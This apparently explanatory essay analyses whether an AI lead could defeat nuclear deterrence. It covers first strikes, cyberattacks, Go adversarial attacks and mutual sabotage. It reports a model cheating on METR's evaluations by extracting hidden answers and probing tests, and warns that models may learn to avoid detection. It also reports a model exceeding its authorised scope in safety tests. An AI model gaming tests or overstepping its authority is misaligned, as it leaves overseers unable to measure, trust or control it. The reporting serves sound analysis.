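Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a country worried about missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A leader with extraordinary surveillance might find them, but it would have trouble proving that none remained.

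### Disabling nuclear command

The calculation with 100 weapons assumed that each weapon's fate was independent of the others'. If all 100 instead depend on one command network, and an attack has a 95% chance of disabling it, an average of five weapons can still fire, as before. But the chance that none can fire rises from 0.6% to 95%, and in the other 5% of cases the rival can fire all 100.

Cyberattacks deserve the most attention. Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* finds that decades of technological change have made nuclear command systems especially vulnerable.

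Real command systems don't rely on a single network. The American one has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be able to locate but not destroy. Fearon recommends isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks, and suggests that printed tables of random codes could protect any radio messages that are still needed. He admits he has no good answer if AI could blackmail or brainwash the people inside the system, but he thinks a country facing an AI like that would have bigger problems.

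Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation, because it might stop some weapons and leave others ready to fire. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership.

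The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored contact with them. A cyberattack might be most useful for delaying a launch order by half an hour while the attacker's missiles were on their way. That is easier to imagine than disabling an arsenal by software alone.

A country can guard against such an attack by giving more officers authority to launch or by making retaliation more automatic, but both make an accidental war more likely. According to SIPRI's assessment, reported in The News, nuclear command systems currently seem to use AI only for supporting tasks such as maintenance and monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have no agreed rules on how to keep humans in control.

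### A surprise attack in peacetime

The strongest case for a successful first strike combines all three routes and starts when the rival isn't expecting war. Pimpale sets it in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that automates much of military research, though not necessarily superintelligence. The attack would work roughly like this:

1. The leader secretly locates the few enemy submarines at sea. In peacetime most other submarines are in port, bombers are at their airfields and mobile launchers are in their garrisons.
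2. Missiles from submarines near the enemy coast, or weapons in orbit, reach their targets in under ten minutes. Pimpale estimates that the enemy's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order retaliation.
3. Cyberattacks and strikes on the leadership delay that order further.
4. Missile defences intercept whatever the rival manages to launch.

This plan greatly improves the attacker's odds, because the attacker has only a few moving targets to find and each step makes up for failures in another. If the strike independently had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the defences independently had a 90% chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that nothing got through would be 61%, compared with 0.6% for the strike alone. If the strike had a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that nothing got past both the strike and the defences would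 be 90%.

The plan depends on the rival staying unprepared. Pimpale estimates that once a country had a sufficient lead in AI, it would need two to five years to build what the plan requires. If the lead were as short as today's, China would have the same AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale replies that the leader would keep improving its weapons faster than the defender could adapt, but this works only if the leader stays far enough ahead the whole time.

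A defender who noticed the preparations could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons, which would undo much of the advantage within days. The attacker would therefore have to hide years of construction. Pimpale suggests it might disguise orbital weapons as data centres in space. Software would be easier to conceal. Winter-Levy warns that if AI suddenly got better at analysing intelligence that a country already collects, rivals might not know anything had changed.

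### Why a first strike cannot be rehearsed

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader could be sure enough of a disarming strike's success to launch one. The strike would have to hit submarines, launchers, silos and command posts almost simultaneously on the first attempt. An engineer needs about 300 successful tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system works at least 99% of the time, but a country can't carry out even one realistic test of a disarming strike.

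The cyber part has the same problem. The leader can't test its malware on the rival's real command network, because the rival might take the test for the start of an attack. The leader could test it on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the leader's knowledge of one of the most secret networks in the world. Fearon adds that an AI's estimate of the odds would have the same weakness, because there would be no real cases to check it against.

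A leader could still practise some parts of an attack. Press describes how the United States used Soviet submarine patrols to practise tracking, and says it is probably doing similar things today. A leader could follow a rival's submarines for years and learn how often it lost track of them. It could also test its own missiles and interceptors, but not whether everything would work together while the enemy was fighting back. The lack of a full rehearsal is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a leader could be nearly certain of success, but a government that would accept, say, a 20% risk of losing several cities might still attack.

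Lalwani asks how a president would react if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. Even if the report were correct, the president would have to rely on it to order an attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. American leaders didn't launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union even during the US atomic monopoly, when the Soviets couldn't retaliate in kind.

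A leader that tried to bargain, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would also face uncertainty. The rival's commanders couldn't test the leader's system either, so they might fear that their weapons would not survive. But they might also decide that the leader was bluffing, and the rival could start building countermeasures once it had been threatened.

### Dominance without disarming the rival

Nuclear weapons deter attacks on a country's most important interests, but they don't protect it from every kind of loss. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they couldn't repair its economy or hold its republics together. A leader in AI might similarly take over a rival's markets, win away its allies and outspend it abroad without giving it a reason to use nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better conventional weapons could also win disputes over less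 important territory, depending on how much each side cared about it.

The Soviet collapse also shows the limits of winning this way. Russia inherited the nuclear arsenal, and three decades later it invaded Ukraine despite American opposition. The United States has armed Ukraine but has not sent troops to fight, largely because of the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy says sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have at best a very mixed record of coercing nuclear powers.

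A commentary published by LawAI argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that countries will take great risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it. The winner could still aim for lasting economic primacy, which does not require disarming its rival.

To keep that position, the leader might have to stop or restrict the rival's AI programme. Whether pressure alone would be enough depends on how much the rival valued the programme. A government that saw AI as just another industry might give in to sanctions, but one that believed its survival depended on AI would bid much higher in Fearon's auction and might risk nuclear war rather than agree to stop.

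## Whether a leader could know its advantage and rely on its systems

Before trying any of these routes to dominance, a leader would have to judge how capable its own AI was, what its rival might have built in secret, and how an untried operation would turn out. It would also have to trust its AI to keep working while an enemy tried to make it fail. Doubts about any of this could deter a leader that had a large enough advantage, and a leader that ignored them might attack without one.

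### Measuring one's own AI

A leader may struggle to measure even its own AI, which should be the easiest system to judge because the leader can test it as often as it likes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could not get a reliable measurement using its usual measure, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

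The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The news site Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that the lowest figure is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, far above either. From these results alone, no one could tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of its competitors or behind them.

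If task length doubles every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 18 months, which is more than twice the current American lead over China. Even the interval for the standard method, from 5 to 40 hours, covers a year of progress. Comparing two models on the same tasks should give a more accurate result than measuring either alone, because a badly chosen task affects both. But the comparison doesn't help if one model cheats more than the other.

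METR could still judge, from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. A leader deciding whether to use an advantage of a few months would need a much finer estimate. The leader could get that estimate more easily than METR, which worked under a confidentiality agreement and had limited access to OpenAI's internal systems. But METR also found that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation itself, and warned that later models might appear to behave better only because they have learned to avoid detection. If that happened, a developer would have trouble judging its own model even with full access to it.

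Testers can also underestimate a model. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that many tasks a model fails with little reasoning become possible when it has more computing power to reason. A leader may therefore have capabilities it hasn't discovered because it hasn't run its models with enough computing power. It may also have capabilities its armed forces can't use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told OpenAI that an armed force can't benefit from AI it is unable to absorb.

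### What a rival might be hiding

Danzig was one of the senior national security figures and other experts whom OpenAI interviewed for the paper. None claimed to be able to predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that decision-makers hear some people predict human extinction and others object that AI "can't add 4 digit numbers". People still argue about whether AI will let small groups undermine states. Pruet and colleagues observe that there is little such argument about lasers and hypersonic missiles, even though those technologies are also partly unpredictable.

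OpenAI chose the interviewees and stands to benefit from the paper's conclusion that AI companies should help governments understand the technology. But the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance, and METR's trouble with a single model suggests they didn't.

A rival's AI is harder to judge than one's own. Scientific progress used to need many people and large investments, so other countries had some idea of what was happening. Pruet and colleagues expect that an advance made inside a small data centre could be almost impossible to see from outside. A rival might also keep a discovery secret for years, as Britain's signals intelligence agency did with public-key cryptography, which much secure communication now relies on.

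A leader could at least estimate its rival's computing power. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to a national purpose in an emergency. A country with more chips spread among many companies might have fewer available in a crisis than a rival that had already connected its data centres to its army. Neither measure would reveal a secret algorithm that made the same chips ten times as useful.

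Small errors in such estimates could matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues describe plans with a "trap" structure, in which a move looks attractive unless someone looks far enough ahead. If the harm only becomes visible 12 decisions later, an AI that plans 10 decisions ahead falls into the trap, while one that plans 13 ahead avoids it. A leader that could set such traps would have a powerful advantage over a rival with a shorter planning horizon. But if it estimated the rival's horizon at 10 decisions when it was actually 13, the plan would fail, and the rival might let the leader believe it was working.

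Even fairly accurate intelligence could mislead a leader. Suppose that analysts judge correctly 90% of the time whether their country has a decisive advantage, but that only 10 of every 100 apparent advantages are real. They will recognise nine of the 10 real advantages and wrongly endorse nine of the 90 false ones, so half of the advantages they endorse will be false. That share rises if decisive advantages are rarer, and sceptics believe they are rare.

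### Drexler's argument against betting on victory

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can have justified confidence of winning one. His argument starts from several kinds of uncertainty that make each other worse:

- Experts disagree about what current AI can do, and new methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power.
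- Automated research adds to the uncertainty. When experiments become faster and cheaper, researchers try more unfamiliar designs, so sudden leaps become more likely.
- States don't know what their rivals know. In 2023 the United States discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Secrecy also keeps a government's own analysts from knowing everything their side knows.
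- Nobody can tell how these uncertainties will change. A breakthrough in surveillance might suddenly remove some of them, or a new AI capability might add others.

Military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians may also interpret the same evidence differently, even within one government. Drexler adds that success in controlled conditions poorly predicts success in war, where the enemy adapts. Tanks, strategic bombing and small drones had effects that few people predicted. A war between two AI-equipped powers might involve weapons and tactics that neither side had seen before.

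This is a good argument against relying on victory, but a weaker one against trying to stay ahead. A country that is unsure whether it can win is equally unsure whether its rival can, so it may race as insurance. Drexler allows for this. He thinks countries can keep their competitive positions while they begin to cooperate on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, and turn mainly to cooperation later. He expects the longer term to be easier to predict than next year, because some capabilities depend on others. For example, AI should first make it possible to write provably secure software, and then to build trustworthy monitoring systems with it. These systems could let rivals check each other's weapons without exposing every secret.

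Drexler also accepts that explosive progress could create an enormous military imbalance, and that it might at some point become clear which side would win. The uncertainty he describes would then no longer restrain the leader. He considers this dangerous too, because a country that expected to lose might take extreme action first.

### How an excellent system can lose

A leader could know exactly how well its AI performs on average and still be wrong about how it would perform in war. Suppose a system fails in one of every 1,000 situations it meets in ordinary use. An enemy who has found that situation and can bring it about at will can make the system fail every time. Brittleness is the tendency of a system that performs well on average to fail badly in unfamiliar conditions or against an opponent who looks for its weak points, and the second kind of failure is more dangerous.

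The board game Go provides the clearest example. Players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and later programs became much stronger. Then Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, the strongest program with public code. Their method was roughly this:

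1. They kept a copy of KataGo fixed and had their own program, the adversary, play it over and over.
2. When the adversary planned a move, it consulted KataGo's own neural network to predict how KataGo would reply.
3. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and so became good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go.

The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. It still sometimes won when KataGo examined ten million. Amateurs could beat the adversary easily. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

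### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer began adding examples of these ring-shaped positions to its training in December 2022, and the improved program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether such repairs would hold against an attacker who could adapt. They examined KataGo's repair and two of their own. For one, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to resist. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

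| Repair | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
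| Different neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then prevented it from taking stones back. This weakness did not involve rings, so the repair could not have covered it. The attacks also took little computing power. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat.

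The repairs did help. A longer search reduced the December 2023 version's losses to the ring attack from 65% to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But the defender had to learn each variation of an attack separately, whereas a person who understands the ring can recognise all of them.

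The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same habits and blind spots may never try the move that would expose them. A military AI trained mainly in simulated battles against copies of itself could have a similar problem.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines the older design with a transformer. A ring attacker that had previously won about 70% of the time won far less often against this network. Tseng and colleagues note that the network still misjudged some ring positions.

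The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had studied the program for months and started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he won the second game by following a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game.

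Shin appears to have won by playing well from a good starting position, without a trick like the ring. He thought KataGo was "too perfect" and would not take desperate risks even when behind. A weaker side in a war might likewise prepare its defences, study the leader's AI and keep the fighting simple. But Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap. He had also trained with AI for years, and a commentator thought that without this training even three stones would have been difficult. A follower cut off from the best AI could not use it to train.

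### From Go to war

Go should be an easy place to make AI reliable, because the rules are fixed and the opponent has few possible moves. An enemy in war has many more ways to attack. The same contest between attack and repair occurs in other kinds of AI. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in machine-learning security in which researchers defend against one kind of attack and others then find a way around the defence. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs adapted to each other over eight generations, on a driving system and on a humanoid robot. The defence often recovered, but some failures persisted, and at one stage the attack programs began to target the new defence. Each machine had only one run, so the results don't establish which side usually wins.

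The Go attackers could play against a copy of the program as often as they liked, which a wartime enemy might not be able to do. The leader would keep its military AI secret, and a surprise attack might be over before the victim had learned anything about the AI. Brittleness should therefore be more of a problem in a long war than in a single quick operation.

Secrecy doesn't remove the problem entirely. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. An enemy could likewise practise on similar systems, or on the leader's own model if it had stolen a copy. Even in a quick operation, the AI would face unfamiliar networks and equipment, so it could fail even if no enemy had studied it.

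AI can also be unreliable by doing more than its operators authorised. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such behaviour could be disastrous in a cyberattack on a nuclear power. A model told to disable data centres might also enter a military command network, and the victim might take this for the start of a nuclear strike.

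OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so the decision shows that unreliability can stop even an eager developer. It is weaker evidence about what a government would do in a crisis, because a government could use a model once under close supervision rather than release it to millions of people. The setback also didn't stop progress for long, since AISI soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to test.

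### Five steps at 80%

An operation can have poor odds even if every part of it will probably work. Suppose a cyberattack on a rival's AI projects requires all of the following:

1. The leader's AI is as capable as tests suggest.
2. The rival has no comparable AI in secret.
3. The attack gets into the important systems.
4. It disables them for long enough to matter.
5. The rival does not respond in a way the leader can't tolerate.

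If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It rises to 59% if each step has a 90% chance, and to 77% at 95%. To be 90% sure of the whole operation, the leader would have to be about 98% sure of each step. METR's results suggest that reaching 98% would be hard even for the first step.

Whether 33% is enough depends on how much the leader would lose if the attack failed. Let G be the leader's gain from success and C its loss from failure, both compared with leaving things as they are. An attack with probability p of success is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently, if p is greater than C/(G + C).

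| Loss from failure, compared with the gain from success | Chance of success needed | Needed for each of five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 87% |
| Twice as large | 67% | 92% |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 98.1% |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 99.8% |

A leader could reasonably accept a 33% chance of success if failure would only expose some hackers and cause a diplomatic quarrel, but even a 90% chance would probably be too low if failure could mean nuclear retaliation. Because nobody can rehearse a disarming nuclear strike in full, a leader would struggle to justify an estimate much above 90%.

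### Why a leader might act anyway

This arithmetic may understate the leader's chances, because the steps, like the six conditions for conversion, aren't independent. Suppose each step has a 98% chance of succeeding if the leader's AI is overwhelmingly better and a 62% chance if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises from 33% to 50%. If the leader could find out which case it was in, it could attack only when its AI was overwhelmingly better, and succeed about 90% of the time. Better measurement of its advantage might therefore help a leader more than a somewhat better model would.

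A leader can also repeat some of the steps. If a step has an 80% chance of working and the leader can try it twice, the chance that at least one attempt works is 96%, assuming the attempts are independent. With a second attempt at each of the five steps, the operation would succeed about 82% of the time. But some failures prevent a second attempt. Hackers can often try another way into a network, whereas a rival that notices half its data centres failing will disconnect the rest. If the leader could repeat only three of the five steps, the operation would succeed about 57% of the time.

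Better AI might reduce both uncertainty and brittleness. It could analyse more intelligence, run more simulations and look for its own weak points before an enemy did. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a method that found attacks with less computing power would let a defender practise against many more. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in Stratego, a game in which players hide their pieces from each other.

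But a rival's AI would look for weak points too. GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that models can become harder to measure as they improve, since a more capable model can find more ways to cheat on a test. If AI did give leaders a clearer view of the strategic situation, Pruet and colleagues warn that this can encourage adventurism by making victory look achievable.

A leader might also attack despite poor odds because it feared what would happen if it waited. Let G be its gain from success, C its loss from failure, and D the loss it expects from waiting. Attacking is then better than waiting if the probability of success is greater than (C − D)/(G + C). Suppose C is ten times G. A leader that expected to lose nothing by waiting would need a 91% chance of success. One that thought waiting would be about two thirds as bad as failure would accept a 33% chance, and one that thought waiting would be just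 as bad as failure would accept any chance above zero.

Some governments have reasoned this way. In 1914 Germany's military leaders believed they could still beat Russia but expected to lose that advantage once Russia had finished expanding its army and railways, around 1917, so several of them preferred to fight sooner. In 1941 Japan was running out of oil because of an American embargo. Admiral Nagano, the head of the naval staff, compared his country to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. Both countries lost the wars they chose, and Japan's leaders knew beforehand that they had little chance in a long one. The United States also expected to lose its atomic monopoly, but it did not start a war to keep it.

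A leader in AI would be more like Germany in 1914 than Japan in 1941, since it would be ahead but afraid of being overtaken. How much it feared this would depend partly on whether it believed that an AI lead could become permanent. If it did, it would expect a rival that overtook it to dominate it, so D would be very large. Weisiger argues that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. A government that believed a lead could be decisive could therefore take a gamble that its own evidence about its AI would not justify.

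## What rivals can do before a lead is used

A follower that expects the leader's next AI system to leave it powerless may also decide to gamble and act before the leader can use that system, perhaps even before it is finished. The follower might protect its own forces, find allies, steal the leader's models, threaten the leader or attack its data centres.

### How much warning each response needs

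Some of these responses take hours and others take years. The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | What the follower needs beforehand | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on data centres | Missiles, a list of targets and a plan | Hours |
| Sabotage by malware already in the leader's networks | An earlier break-in | Minutes to days |
| Sending missile submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons | Crews and working equipment | Days |
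| Theft of a model | An insider or a way into the developer's network | Days |
| Sabotage by hackers who start outside | Skilled hackers or capable AI | Six months or more at human speed |
| Allied restrictions on supplies | Allies that control something the leader needs | About a year |
| Moving its own data centres underground | Engineers and a great deal of money | Several years |

The six-month figure is based on the Russian attacks on Ukraine's power companies and on Kyivstar. The estimate for allies is based on the chip controls against China. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, and similar controls took effect in Japan in July 2023 and in the Netherlands in September 2023.

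Most fast responses have to be prepared well in advance. A follower that waits until it sees the danger may still have time to launch missiles, but not to break into a network and learn how it works. The follower therefore has a reason to plant malware years before expecting to use it, as American officials believe Volt Typhoon was doing. It can make a threat immediately, but the threat works only if the leader thinks the follower can carry it out.

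### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain dominance through AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

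They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not its builders keep control of it. If they lose control, the AI endangers everyone, and if they keep control, they can dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have a motive for sabotage in either case, and a leader that understands this should expect to lose its project before it is finished. The proposed ladder of sabotage has five rungs:

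1. Espionage. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones to learn what to attack.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or blackmailed insiders tamper with the training data or the model's parameters, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints its developers.
3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attack on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
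5. Broader hostilities. The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks can do enough damage. Delaney gives a similar list but adds assassinating AI researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics over a huge area. Delaney thinks China would be less likely to take an action the more severe it is.

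The argument for deterrence depends on sabotage being much easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. The leader would also face more than one rival. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of disabling the project, it would have about a 22% chance of surviving.

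Covert sabotage can give the follower time without deterring the leader. Training runs sometimes go wrong by themselves, so a developer may not realise that anyone has interfered. That protects the saboteur, but a leader that blames its own software has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage, and to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting inspectors check which ones are used to develop superintelligence and which only run ordinary services.

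### What the argument needs

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear deterrence might survive, and many influential people in China doubt that language models lead to superintelligence |
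| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or carry on in protected data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that these threats and attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so only the first two premises are needed, and their joint probability is 42%. Six months is about the length of the current American lead, so China could erase it even if the United States refused to back down.

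The third premise matters more for what happens next. Delaney's figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and the premises affect each other. Delaney notes, for example, that China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

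*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticises the proposal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the main objections and offers an alternative.

Mazarr objects that intelligence about a rival's AI would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is more optimistic about detection, because American developers probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But even a spy with full access to a project would learn only what its AI can do now. The follower also needs to know what the AI will make possible in a year, and the developers may not know that themselves.

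Rivals also have no obvious point at which to attack, because a leader can add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably violate NATO airspace more often if it knew that NATO would never shoot. The comparison is imperfect because American companies have commercial reasons to keep building data centres, and could cross China's limit without seeking dominance.

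Escalation is the most serious problem with sabotage. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks fewer targets might be enough, since computing power for AI is still very concentrated. But China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could be sure was not carrying a nuclear warhead, so even a conventional strike on one data centre might look like the start of a nuclear attack. This makes cyberattack the most plausible form of sabotage. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

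### When the prize is too large to deter

A very large first-mover advantage could also undermine deterrence, because a threat that would stop a race for a modest advantage might not stop a race for permanent dominance. Let G be what the leader gains if its project succeeds, S what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and q the chance that the sabotage succeeds. The leader is better off giving up only if qS is greater than (1 − q)G, that is, if q is greater than G/(G + S). If G equals S, sabotage must have more than a 50% chance of success to deter the leader. If G is nine times S, the chance must be more than 90%, and if G is 99 times S, more than 99%.

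Mazarr points out that the threat of attack also expires, because a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a country gains nothing by hurrying because its enemy can still retaliate after being attacked, but here a leader has reason to rush or to hide its progress. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the prize could tempt states to take enormous risks, including a more than 10% chance of losing control of their AI.

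A larger prize also gives the follower more reason to attack, so q may rise with G. The leader may also lose much more than some data centres, because sabotage could lead to nuclear war. That risk might deter even a bid for permanent dominance, but the deterrence would then come mostly from nuclear weapons.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race to superintelligence already believe. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that racing is dangerous on exactly these assumptions:

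1. The advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence.
2. A nuclear-armed rival will therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its survival.
3. The rival can't wait for the project to succeed, because by then it will be too weak to resist.
4. It may decide that a limited attack is less dangerous than waiting, since the leader might not respond to a limited attack with nuclear weapons.

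A leader could escape the trap if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman dismiss all three. The first contradicts the assumptions, and a project on this scale would be hard to hide. If rivals expect to win, the race must be close, so the leader can't count on winning either.

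China probably hasn't attacked American AI projects so far because it thinks it can still win and doubts how much it would lose by falling behind. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe the competition as gradual and do not suggest that China sees a strategic defeat approaching. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. China's restraint might not last if the American lead grew, because China would then have less hope of winning and more evidence of what it stood to lose.

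Katzke and Futerman add that a state that avoided war could still lose control of its superintelligence, and that even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could take over the government. For these reasons they describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

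Whether a government prefers racing to restraint depends on how good it expects the outcome of racing to be. Suppose it values winning alone at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and disaster at 0. If it were certain to avoid disaster, it would race even against a rival that held back. If it thought it had an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, its chance of avoiding all three would be only 51%. Racing would then be worth about 5, and the government would prefer restraint as long as it could check that its rival was holding back too.

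Root's game-theory study begins with a prisoner's dilemma and is more pessimistic about cooperation. Competition gets worse when Root adds wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model. But Root finds that the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In both studies, then, restraint depends on governments fearing the technology as well as each other.

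### When a preventive attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI might tempt a state to start a war. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including how large and how fast it would be
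- how well the available kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, or that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

A preventive attack is most likely when a rival's leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Almost the same beliefs support the dominance doctrine. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the pressure to attack is weaker because the rival expects to have time to catch up.

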